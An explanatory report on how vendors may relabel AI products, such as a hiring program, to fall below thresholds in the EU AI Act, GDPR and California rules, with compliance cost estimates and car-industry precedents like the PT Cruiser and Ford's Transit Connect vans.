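# Strategic relabeling of AI systems to fall below regulatory and safety thresholds

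## What is strategic relabeling, and why do thresholds invite it?

Strategic relabeling means changing how an AI system is described or packaged to escape duties under a law or a company policy, without a matching reduction in the system's risk. The practice depends on thresholds, which are lines above which extra duties apply. Most of the important AI rules have at least one, since few legislators want to treat a spam filter like a program that screens job applicants. Very often, the company that would bear the duties decides which side of the line its system falls on.

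A company might make a program that reads job applications, scores them, and shows them to a recruiter with the best scores first. The company could sell it as a system that selects candidates. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, and makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, test its accuracy, provide for human oversight and run a quality management system. The company could instead sell the same program as a preparatory aid that sorts applications before a recruiter reads them and decides. It could then try to invoke the Article 6(3) exemption, which lets a company declare a system in a listed use not high-risk because its task is minor. The exemption would remove most of the duties without any change to the code.

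The second description might not qualify the system for the exemption, which excludes systems that profile people, because a score for each applicant looks a lot like profiling. But the company itself assesses whether the exemption applies, so the label stands until somebody challenges it.

Duties under the Act also differ between providers and deployers. The provider, here the software company, develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, here the employer, uses the system under its own authority. Providers have most of the duties. They also write the intended purpose, which is the use they state for the system in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Advisory framing, as in the second description of the hiring program, presents the output as advice to a person who supposedly makes the decision. It therefore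 relies on human review, which is a person's examination of an AI output before it takes effect. The term covers both a recruiter who reads every application and one who clicks "confirm" on the top ten.

### Lines about roles, uses and numbers

Some thresholds depend on the role a system plays in a decision. Workday, a maker of recruiting software, has proposed policies that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a "consequential decision". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian note in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) that this wording could let the company argue that software that only collates signals about candidates is not covered.

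Other thresholds depend on a system's stated use, as in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and European medical device law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) notes that under medical device law, classification as a device depends on the use the manufacturer specifies. Two identical programs can therefore have different legal status if their manuals state different uses.

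Other thresholds are based on measured size or capability. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a proxy for its capability. AI companies' own safety policies set similar thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon.

A company can get below a threshold based on a system's role or use by rewording its description and perhaps adding a confirm button. Rewording doesn't get a system under a numerical limit, so the company has to train the model differently, count differently or pick a different test. That takes more work but leaves less evidence in the sales material.

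### Four ways to respond to a line

The maker of the hiring program has about four options. It can classify the program honestly as high-risk and meet the duties that follow. It can remove the scores and ranking, keep only a function that converts applications into a common format, and call the result preparatory. Its duties then fall because the risk has fallen, as the threshold's drafters intended. It can keep the scores, rename them "match insights", add a line to the manual saying that the recruiter has the final say, and change nothing else. Or it can falsely tell the authority that the program produces no scores, which is unlawful.

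Only the renaming is strategic relabeling in the strict sense, though the boundaries with redesign and misstatement are unclear. Adding a confirm button does change the product, but whether it amounts to a redesign depends on whether the recruiters who click it catch the system's mistakes, and people tend to follow automated advice even when it is wrong (automation bias). A manual that is misleading enough becomes a misstatement, and it is up to courts to decide how misleading that is.

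Thresholds invite strategic relabeling because duties increase sharply at the threshold, while risk usually rises gradually. A system just below the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it, yet its developer may have far fewer duties. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that duties which grow with assessed risk give firms a reason to "minimise formal exposure rather than substantive impact", and that firms can split up or rebrand high-risk systems without materially reducing harm. Paz regards this as rational adaptation under competition, not as misconduct. Paz's white paper contains no data on how often firms do it.

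### Avoidance aimed at scope, exemptions and categories

The most systematic account so far is by Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, who searched the AI Act for loopholes the way a security tester searches a computer system for vulnerabilities. They call the conduct they looked for "avoision", an older legal term for behaviour between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Their taxonomy includes a behaviour only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm, for instance by saving compliance costs. This excludes lying to an authority, which is unlawful, and redesigning a system to truly lower its risk, which is consistent with the Act's intent.

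They sort what remains by the part of the law that the firm exploits.

| Target | What the firm gains | Moves that Yew and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the Act | No duties at all | Adding a human or a layer of ordinary software on top of the AI; running the AI abroad so that only a person's decision reaches the EU |
| Exemptions | Relief from all or some duties | Presenting commercial work as scientific research; releasing a model as open source while withholding what makes it useful |
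| Categories | Lighter duties | Presenting an education tool as a general-purpose model; choosing benchmarks on which a model looks less capable; staying under the training limit; narrowing the intended purpose |

The taxonomy also includes moves that are not strategic relabeling. Keeping "research" results secret mainly hurts competitors, and moving a server abroad changes a location rather than a description. Several of the moves do fit, and three are directly relevant to the hiring program.

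A "human veneer" is a person placed between an AI and its effect. The Act covers systems that are "machine-based" and operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The maker of a program that only gives advice, which a human may ignore, could claim that it is not an AI system because it runs partly on a human and has no autonomy of its own. Yew and colleagues object that the veneer may do little to reduce harm, since people over-rely on AI advice and pass on its errors. They add that a system outside the Act also escapes its oversight requirements, so the provider would not have to take the precautions that might make human review effective. The claim also looks legally weak, because the same definition lists "recommendations" alongside decisions as outputs of an AI system, which suggests that the Act covers advisory tools. Providers would probably have more success arguing that an advisory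 system's task is too minor to count as high-risk.

"Reverse AI-washing" is a playful term for presenting AI as ordinary software. (The more familiar AI-washing is selling ordinary software, or human labour, as AI.) The Act's introductory recitals exclude "simpler traditional software" and systems that run on rules defined only by people. A company could have an AI model tag each application with qualities such as "leadership" and then use a fixed formula to add up the tags. The formula that produces the ranking would be easy to check, but the errors and biases would be in the tags.

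A provider can shift its duties to deployers by narrowing a system's stated uses. If a deployer changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. This gives providers a reason to be what Yew and colleagues call "unimaginative" about what customers will do. The hiring vendor might state that its program is for organising files. An employer that uses it to reject people has then changed the purpose and holds the duties, possibly without knowing it and without access to the training data needed to fulfil them. Broadening the stated uses can also help a provider avoid duties. A company that sells to schools can avoid the high-risk label attached to education by calling its product general-purpose, with education as one of many uses.

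These are hypotheses. In June 2025, when the Act was new, Yew and colleagues wrote that there was so far "little documentation" of such behaviour under it. They also noted that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and might rule out some of the moves. The closest they come to a current example is that Google and Anthropic offer AI technologies in education that developers describe as general-purpose. This is equally consistent with relabeling and with the products being general-purpose.

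### What compliance costs

Whether relabeling makes economic sense depends on how much it saves a firm. Yew and colleagues cite costs of up to €400,000 to make a system compliant, and an overhead of up to 17% of development cost. Both figures come from a study by Renda and colleagues, which the European Commission ordered for its original 2021 proposal, and both are upper estimates for particular kinds of firms.

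The 17% figure is based on a model product that costs €170,000 to develop. Renda and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of five requirements: €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for record-keeping, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. These add up to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, for a firm that would otherwise do none of this. After allowing for what firms do anyway and for learning over time, they expected the 2025 figure to be around 36% lower, which brings the overhead to about 11%. Their estimate leaves out legal fees, which the firms they surveyed considered an important part of the cost.

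The €400,000 figure rests on the estimates of one expert in health software at Philips, who described a company of 100 people bringing one medical device to market with no quality management system in place. Setting up such a system and getting the product assessed would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and keeping it compliant would cost another €71,400 a year, for a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-industry think tank, Mueller presented "up to €400,000" as what a typical small or mid-sized enterprise would face. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that this was a "truly exceptional case", because most such companies already have quality systems. Mueller replied that this assumption only confirmed that the law would favour incumbents.

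CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the study, also objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It stressed that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only to firms that meet none of the requirements already. It also suggested that Mueller had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400 together. That is a little unfair, since CEPS's own study prints the sum. But for a firm of 50 employees, the largest that Mueller's report counted as small, the study gives a maximum of €319,000.

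Later estimates vary widely. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform puts the cost for small firms at about €300,000 or about €4 million, depending on the method. For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with a parliamentary draft of the rules would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build the model. If these estimates are roughly right, direct cost is a decent reason to relabel a €170,000 hiring tool but not a frontier model. Delay may matter more for frontier models, since Renda and colleagues named late market entry as a major cost but did not estimate its size.

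The number of systems that count as high-risk affects the total cost more than these unit costs do. The Commission assumed about 10% of AI systems would qualify, while Mueller argued that the listed sectors make up as much as 35% of the economy. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said the whole dispute depends on the size of the high-risk share. A single firm can likewise save part of its compliance cost through cheaper paperwork, but nearly all of it by staying out of the high-risk category. Fines, which reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue for the gravest breaches, push firms to avoid open violations and comply with the letter of the law, which they can still do by relabeling.

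### A car that counted as a truck

Because there is so little evidence from AI, the useful precedent comes from American cars. Federal fuel-economy rules set a minimum average for each maker's passenger cars and a separate, lower one for its light trucks. Around 2001, the light-truck minimum was 20.7 miles per gallon. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007) allowed a vehicle to qualify as a light truck if its owner could remove the seats with simple tools to create a flat cargo floor.

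Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small retro-styled car, met that test. CBS News reported that the company built it on the platform of the Dodge Neon, an ordinary compact, and satisfied the regulator by flattening the back floor and making the rear seats removable. At 27 miles per gallon, the Cruiser was efficient for a truck, so it raised the average of a fleet that included sport-utility vehicles at 15. A Sierra Club campaigner complained that each PT Cruiser sold let the company sell one more gas guzzler. The actual number was about 0.6. The rules average fuel burned per mile, so the number *n* of 15-mpg vehicles that one Cruiser could offset solves (1 + *n*) / (1/27 + *n*/15) = 20.7.

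The Cruiser burned the same amount of fuel whether it was labeled a truck or a car, so the harm came from what the truck label allowed elsewhere in the fleet. The flat floor was a real change to the product, and some buyers presumably liked it, but it had no bearing on fuel consumption, which the rule existed to control. A human veneer on an AI system may likewise be a real component that satisfies the test without reducing the hazard.

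Regulators eventually rewrote the test. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reports that a spokesman for the road safety agency said the Cruiser would no longer be a truck under the new rules. One route into the truck category now required three rows of seats as well as expandable cargo space. The U.S. Department of Energy calculated that the vehicles likely to move back into the car category had made up about 6% of light vehicle sales in the 2008 model year.

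Yew and colleagues give a different account, in which Chrysler chose the distance between the wheels to escape the car category and avoided a tariff by importing its vehicles with rear seats that it later removed. But the definition at the time depended on the seats and floor, and court records attribute the import scheme to Ford.

### Intent and effect

The Ford case shows how hard it can be to prove purpose. According to the U.S. Court of International Trade, Ford built Transit Connect vans in Turkey to fill customers' orders for cargo vans, but shipped them with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. The duty on passenger vehicles was 2.5%, compared with 25% on cargo vans. A contractor removed the seats before the vans left the port. The facts were largely undisputed, yet the court ruled for Ford in 2017, holding that the later removal of the seat was "immaterial".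 *Ford Analysis* (2017), a post on a customs-law blog, calls that holding decisive. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2019 because the lower court should have considered intended use, according to Justia's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2019). The U.S. government's *Government Response* in the appeal cites evidence that Ford had designed the seat to "be scrapped". Ford settled for $365 million in 2024, about twelve model years after the vans at issue, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024).

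An AI provider that relabels its product by rewriting a manual leaves no physical evidence that it did so to avoid a rule. Motives are also usually mixed. A vendor may call its hiring program an aid because that lowers its duties, because recruiters dislike the idea of a machine that selects people, and because its engineers sincerely believe the recruiter decides. Chrysler's spokesman was unusually frank in saying, in a 2002 article quoted by The Autopian, that the "primary advantage" of truck status was the fuel-economy rules. Even proof that a company wanted to avoid a rule does not establish whether the public was worse off. According to the summary in *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), the legal scholar argues that some technology developed to get around regulation turns out to be unexpectedly beneficial.

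The effect on risk can be studied without any of this. A researcher with access to the hiring program's logs can compare the months before and after the new description. One measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human decision departs from the AI output. A low rate alone proves little, because the program may be right, so the researcher also needs cases where it is known to be wrong, and ideally a group of recruiters who work without the scores. The difference between their shortlists and those of recruiters who see the scores measures the program's material influence, its effect on the substance of decisions. This comparison cannot show that the vendor acted strategically. But if the shortlists follow the scores as closely after the rewording as before, and as many applicants are wrongly rejected, then the rewording reduced the duties without reducing the risk.

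## When does the EU AI Act treat a tool as narrow or preparatory?

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems before they reach the market, mainly by the purpose the provider states for them. The provider has to establish whether its product is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, and whether that purpose matches a use in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring. If it does, the system is high-risk unless its task meets one of the four conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

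The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, but regulators will probably start from them. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. It had apparently not done so by late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the latest official steps under the Act without mentioning adoption.

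### From the product to the listed use

Most hiring programs clearly meet the definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The provider's wording matters when determining the program's intended purpose. Sales material counts as much as the manual, so a vendor can't safely give customers one description and regulators another. In the draft's general principles, the European Commission warns that a clause in the terms of service alone doesn't exclude high-risk uses if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. For example, the terms might forbid customers to select candidates with the hiring program, while the vendor's website shows a recruiter picking the top five people from a sorted list. On the Commission's reading, selection would be part of the intended purpose despite the ban.

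If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This approach would defeat one of the tactics that Yew and colleagues describe, in which a company that sells to schools calls its product general-purpose.

Courts might not accept the Commission's reading, which infers a system's intended purpose partly from what is foreseeable. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. A provider that bans hiring uses in every document and never advertises them probably stays outside Annex III, even if it suspects that some customers ignore the ban.

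When an employer takes over the provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose, the original provider must normally give the employer documentation, information about known limitations and technical access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removes this obligation if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

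Annex III covers only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Small differences in what a system does can determine whether it is covered. In one example from the European Commission, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not covered, because it only verifies identity. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it is covered because it performs remote biometric identification.

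The listed use for recruitment includes placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads "evaluating" broadly to include a system that "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if it does not determine who gets the job. A program that helps applicants tailor their CVs to a vacancy is not covered, because the applicant controls it and the employer has no part in its use.

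Adding a person to the process does not take a system out of a listed use. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which a provider intends its system. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid that category by promising oversight. For tools that manage existing workers, the Commission adds that a system "makes decisions" even when a person formally decides but relies significantly on its output. If this reading holds, a provider cannot take its system out of a listed use by calling it advisory, and has to argue that the exemption applies.

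### The four conditions

The exemption depends on whether a system materially influences a decision. Under recital 53 of the Act, a system does not do so if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and therefore its outcome. The legislators assumed that four kinds of task normally have no such impact, and a provider needs to show only that its system fits one of them.

Condition (a) is a *narrow procedural task*, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates. The European Commission's examples include a program that sorts school applications by the grade the pupil is applying for, and one that files visa documents into fixed folders and marks exact copies. Such a program may also flag incomplete forms so that the office can send them back. The task is no longer narrow if the program labels documents "useful" or "less useful",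 scores or ranks them, hides some of them or suggests what to do next, because the official would then be relying on the program's assessment of the evidence.

The same distinction applies to programs that write job descriptions. If a recruiter lists the tasks and necessary qualifications and the program only turns them into text, the Commission would exempt it. If the program works out the qualifications itself from a rough description of the post, it is high-risk, since those qualifications affect who can get the job. The two programs could have nearly identical interfaces and output.

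Condition (b) covers a task that *improves the result of a previously completed human activity*. A person must have finished the work before the AI refines the result. Polishing a finished text qualifies, and the European Commission says that flagging errors or contradictions in finished work does too. Proposing a substantially different solution does not qualify. The Commission also writes that the improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected, which is hard to reconcile with flagging errors. If a program correctly points out that a recruiter overlooked a candidate's diploma, correcting the mistake may get that candidate an interview. Perhaps the Commission means that the program may flag the error as long as a person draws the conclusion, but the draft is unclear on this.

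Condition (c) covers *detecting decision-making patterns or deviations from them*. The standard example is a program that flags when a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern. The European Commission accepts that this condition allows AI a more substantive role than the others do, because a deviation the program finds can lead a person to revise a decision. It therefore requires the human assessment to be complete, and the program may only compare that assessment with past decisions, not infer criteria from them and propose a new assessment. The program also must not replace or influence the earlier assessment "without proper human review". The Commission takes "proper" to mean that the reviewer reconsiders the elements of the original assessment together with the program's result, and that the program explains the discrepancy as well as flagging it.

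Condition (d) covers a *preparatory task*, one that comes before the actual assessment. Recital 53 mentions indexing, searching, processing and linking files. The European Commission gives the example of a program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. The officer still has to apply this general information to the person in question. When a program produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", the Commission considers its role decisive, so the task is no longer preparatory, even if the officer reads the recommendation before starting work on the file. The condition therefore depends on what the program produces as well as when, and a later human decision is not enough to make the task preparatory.

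Conditions (a) and (d) overlap. A narrow procedural task can take place during an assessment or before it, and if it comes before, it can meet both conditions. The Commission seems to have confused the two when it described one CV-organising tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cited the point on preparatory tasks. The overlap matters little to providers, who need to meet only one condition but must name the one they rely on in their written assessment.

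Human involvement has no effect on whether a use is listed, but the European Commission allows a provider to cite its type and degree to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves finished human work. However, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". If recruiters read every application in full and the program only checks their notes for contradictions, the recruiters' work comes first and determines what is left for the program to do. If the program instead scores the applications, having a recruiter confirm the result does not change the program's task.

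### The bar on profiling

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, however minor its task. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. According to the European Commission, processing is profiling if it is automated, uses personal data, and aims to evaluate personal aspects of somebody. AI processing is always automated and a CV consists largely of personal data, so disputes in recruitment are nearly always about whether the system evaluates people. Predicting how well somebody would do a job is profiling, but grouping people by age, sex or height may not be.

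Profiling people other than applicants also rules out the exemption. In another example, a program looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions, which would normally fit condition (c), but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. The European Commission considers this profiling, so the program loses the exemption. A similar audit that uses anonymised records and does not assess individual recruiters keeps the exemption.

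The Commission gives profiling as the reason for refusing the exemption only once in its list of high-risk recruitment tools, for background checks that put applicants into risk categories. For programs that rank, score or shortlist applicants, it mostly relies on their influence on the decision. Profiling looks like the stronger argument, because the binding text of the Act denies the exemption to systems that profile people, and an authority that invokes this rule does not have to show that anybody followed the program's advice. A vendor would find it much harder to deny that a suitability score evaluates the applicant than to claim, perhaps truthfully, that recruiters often ignore the score.

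### One recruitment tool in six versions

The hiring program from the earlier examples could reach the market in at least six versions, all aimed at the same recruiters.

| What the program does | Likely class under the draft | Closest support in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts names, degrees and past jobs into database fields | Exempt | A tool that organises CVs in a searchable internal database |
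| Sorts applications by the post the applicant chose | Exempt, by analogy | Sorting school applications by grade |
| Marks CVs as "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | Such labels are value judgements |
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | A matching tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" |
| Recommends whom to interview | High-risk | A specific recommendation is not preparatory |
| Acts as an agent that does all of this in sequence | High-risk as a whole | Linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose together |

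Extraction is the easiest case for the vendor, since the program only copies what applicants wrote. Sorting by post also looks safe if the applicant named the post. If the program decides which post suits the applicant, it matches people to jobs, which the European Commission counts as high-risk. A vendor could label either product "sorts applications by post". The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, is less precise. It gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk tool without specifying what the software sorts by.

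A vendor whose tool marks CVs as "useful" could change the label to "complete". That label would be accurate if the mark depended only on whether the applicant had filled in every field, and checking for missing fields can be a narrow procedural task. But if the mark also disappeared whenever an applicant lacked experience at a large company, the tool would be judging suitability. An authority would have to examine what makes the mark change, because it could not learn this from the screen or the manual.

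The European Commission classifies the program in its ranking example as high-risk even though recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its suggestions, which is the defence a vendor would most naturally raise. The Commission's reason is that the program's scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. In the background-check example, the Commission goes further, noting that human review is formally part of the process but that in practice the program's output heavily influences who advances.

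The line between extraction and ranking is less clear than it appears in the table. Recruiters can search the exempt CV database. The high-risk tools include a sourcing program that searches the web and the agency's own CV databases using criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for people with five years' experience also gets a list of names. The Commission may be distinguishing an exact filter, which returns everyone who meets the stated criterion, from a program that infers who matches. It does not explain this, and modern search tools usually do some of both. A vendor that wants to make a ranking program sound lower-risk would probably call it a search tool.

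The European Commission proposes to judge the agent's whole configuration. If several AI components have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence an individual decision, they would count as one system and lose their individual exemptions. The stated aim is to prevent circumvention by system design. A vendor therefore would not avoid the rules by dividing its agent into an extractor, a sorter and a ranker with separate manuals. A procedural component could keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case.

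The extractor may fail that last requirement. It structures data, and if a ranking program uses those data, the extractor feeds an influential output. On a strict reading, the exempt extractor becomes part of a high-risk system as soon as somebody connects it to a ranker. That makes sense when one company sells both. But when an employer buys them from two vendors and links them, the vendors may not have intended the combination, and the employer might become the provider of a system it never considered its own. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities pass along this chain.

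An employer could also screen applicants without a hiring vendor, by giving a general-purpose agent a folder of applications and asking for the five best candidates. If the agent's provider markets it for any office task and does not consistently exclude recruitment, the Commission's approach to broad descriptions would make the agent high-risk from the start. If the provider does exclude recruitment, the employer has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

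### What the exemption gets right, and where it is weak

There is a strong case for an exemption because many tools used in sensitive areas do minor work. The European Commission lists recruitment tools that check a lawyer's bar membership against an official register, find interview times in people's calendars, or email applicants to confirm receipt of their applications. Few people would want the makers of such tools to follow the full set of high-risk procedures. Without an exemption, these vendors would also have an incentive to argue that their products fall outside Annex III entirely. A vendor that uses the exemption must at least write down its reasoning and register the system.

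The provider decides before the sale whether its own product qualifies for the exemption. Its written assessment must describe the system's intended purpose, identify the listed use it falls under, name the condition the provider relies on and explain why the system does not profile anyone. Nobody has to approve this document first, although authorities can ask for it, reclassify the system and impose penalties. The provider knows the product better than anyone else and saves the most money if it qualifies. The Commission's insistence on reading the conditions narrowly is therefore important, but it only restrains providers that expect authorities to check their assessments.

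The conditions also replace any general assessment of risk. The European Commission calls them exhaustive and accepts that a system meeting one of them may qualify "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". A vendor whose program performs an approved kind of task therefore does not have to prove that it is harmless. Such proof would not exempt a very accurate ranking program, because no condition covers harmless rankings.

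An extractor could do serious damage if it often failed to recognise foreign degrees and left the field empty. Recruiters who search the database by degree would never see those applicants, even though the program had not scored or recommended anyone. The Commission might answer that the conditions must be read in light of the general rule against material influence. That reading would cover the extractor only if someone knew about the errors, and the provider's intended purpose is accurate extraction. The exemption also removes the duties to check data quality and test accuracy, which could reveal the errors.

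Condition (c) has a similar problem. The exemption depends partly on the system's users carrying out a proper review, but the provider classifies the system before any of them has done so. The provider can include the review in its instructions, but it cannot make the deployer's staff reopen each file. Once the system is exempt, the Act's rules for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, no longer apply. One could argue that a deployer who skips the review is using the system for a new purpose and therefore takes on the provider's duties, but the draft does not go that far.

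The Commission can fix some of this without a new law. The Act lets it add or change conditions through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. For instance, it could require a provider that relies on condition (a) to test for systematic errors. That would slightly raise costs for the maker of the calendar tool, which is presumably why the legislators left this requirement out.

### Safety components and a possible second route

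Some AI systems are high-risk even though they don't appear in Annex III. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check against those laws. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply to these systems, but a provider can try to avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its AI is not a safety component.

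The July 2026 amendment reworded Article 3(14), so that a component now fulfils a safety function if its purpose is to protect people or property from harm by preventing or reducing a danger. Recital 7 adds that the provider determines this purpose, and excludes systems intended solely for functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Read on its own, the recital seems to let providers relabel their systems. For example, a lift manufacturer could describe the AI that controls the cabin as performance optimisation because it shortens waiting times.

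The exclusion is much narrower in the binding articles. The new Article 6(1a) excludes only systems "solely used" for non-safety aspects of those functions. Article 6(1b) then overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety, and the definition in Article 3(14) contains a similar alternative. The lift's AI is therefore a safety component if a fault could move the cabin while the doors are open, whatever the manual calls it, but not if a fault would only make people wait longer.

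The amendment opens another route, but a narrow one, in which a provider would mostly argue about what would happen after a failure. It might claim that a mechanical lock would stop the cabin and keep everyone safe, which an engineer can test. It might also claim that an attentive operator would notice the fault in time. This claim is another case of the human veneer, and it is unclear from the new wording whether a provider may rely on it.

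The same change affects the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, because that entry also depends on the term "safety component" and Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation". A company that supplies AI to a water or electricity network could therefore present it as an efficiency tool, but the same test of what happens when it fails would apply. The change does not affect the hiring program, because the recruitment entry does not use the term.

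The European Union also narrowed the product route in a way that has little to do with labels. In June, the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Artificial intelligence* (2026) had said that the Commission's draft reading of the conformity-assessment test would cover substantially more systems. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the test if it needs an outside assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that harms nobody.

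### When the duties start

This classification has no legal force yet. The European Union postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It cited the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

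The delay matters because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply. The European Union has clarified that the date of the first unit determines this, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program before the cut-off date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Private vendors, however, have a reason to launch early and then describe each later update as minor, even one that turns an extractor into a ranker.

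## How do other laws separate assisting a decision from making one?

The EU AI Act classifies a hiring program before sale, mainly by the purpose its provider states. Several other laws impose duties when somebody uses the program, depending on the part its output plays in a decision about a person. They range from covering only decisions based "solely" on automation to covering any technology that "assists" a human. A vendor that calls its program advisory therefore has a good argument under some of these laws and almost none under others.

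### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing ...", if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. The law's recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of such a decision.

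Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an employer cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a recruiter click "confirm", even though a literal reading of the article would allow it. The authorities warn that a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement", and they require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

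The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

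The Court rejected this advisory framing and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If the score were only a preparatory step, the woman would have had rights against the bank, which could not explain the score, but not against the agency, which could. The judges saw a risk that companies would use this gap to circumvent Article 22.

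A vendor that scores applicants on its own servers and sends the results to employers looks a lot like SCHUFA. The judgment applies less clearly to an employer that runs the program itself, because no third party is involved. The dispute would then be about whether the employer's recruiter really decides. The Court also did not define "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether following the ranking 70% of the time would be.

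Later developments have left this boundary mostly intact. In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a court or authority must weigh any claim of trade secrecy. The ruling made it more burdensome for a company to fall under the rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. This would make the contract exception easier to use but keep the word "solely". The United Kingdom, which inherited the GDPR, now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful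 must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

### California's test of the reviewer

California's privacy regulations reach only a little further, even though they cover technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

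The California test is therefore close to a "solely" test, but it adds a quality standard for the human's review. The standard covers the reviewer's knowledge, work and powers, not how often they disagree with the program. A recruiter who conscientiously reads every score and CV but always interviews the program's top five would meet it.

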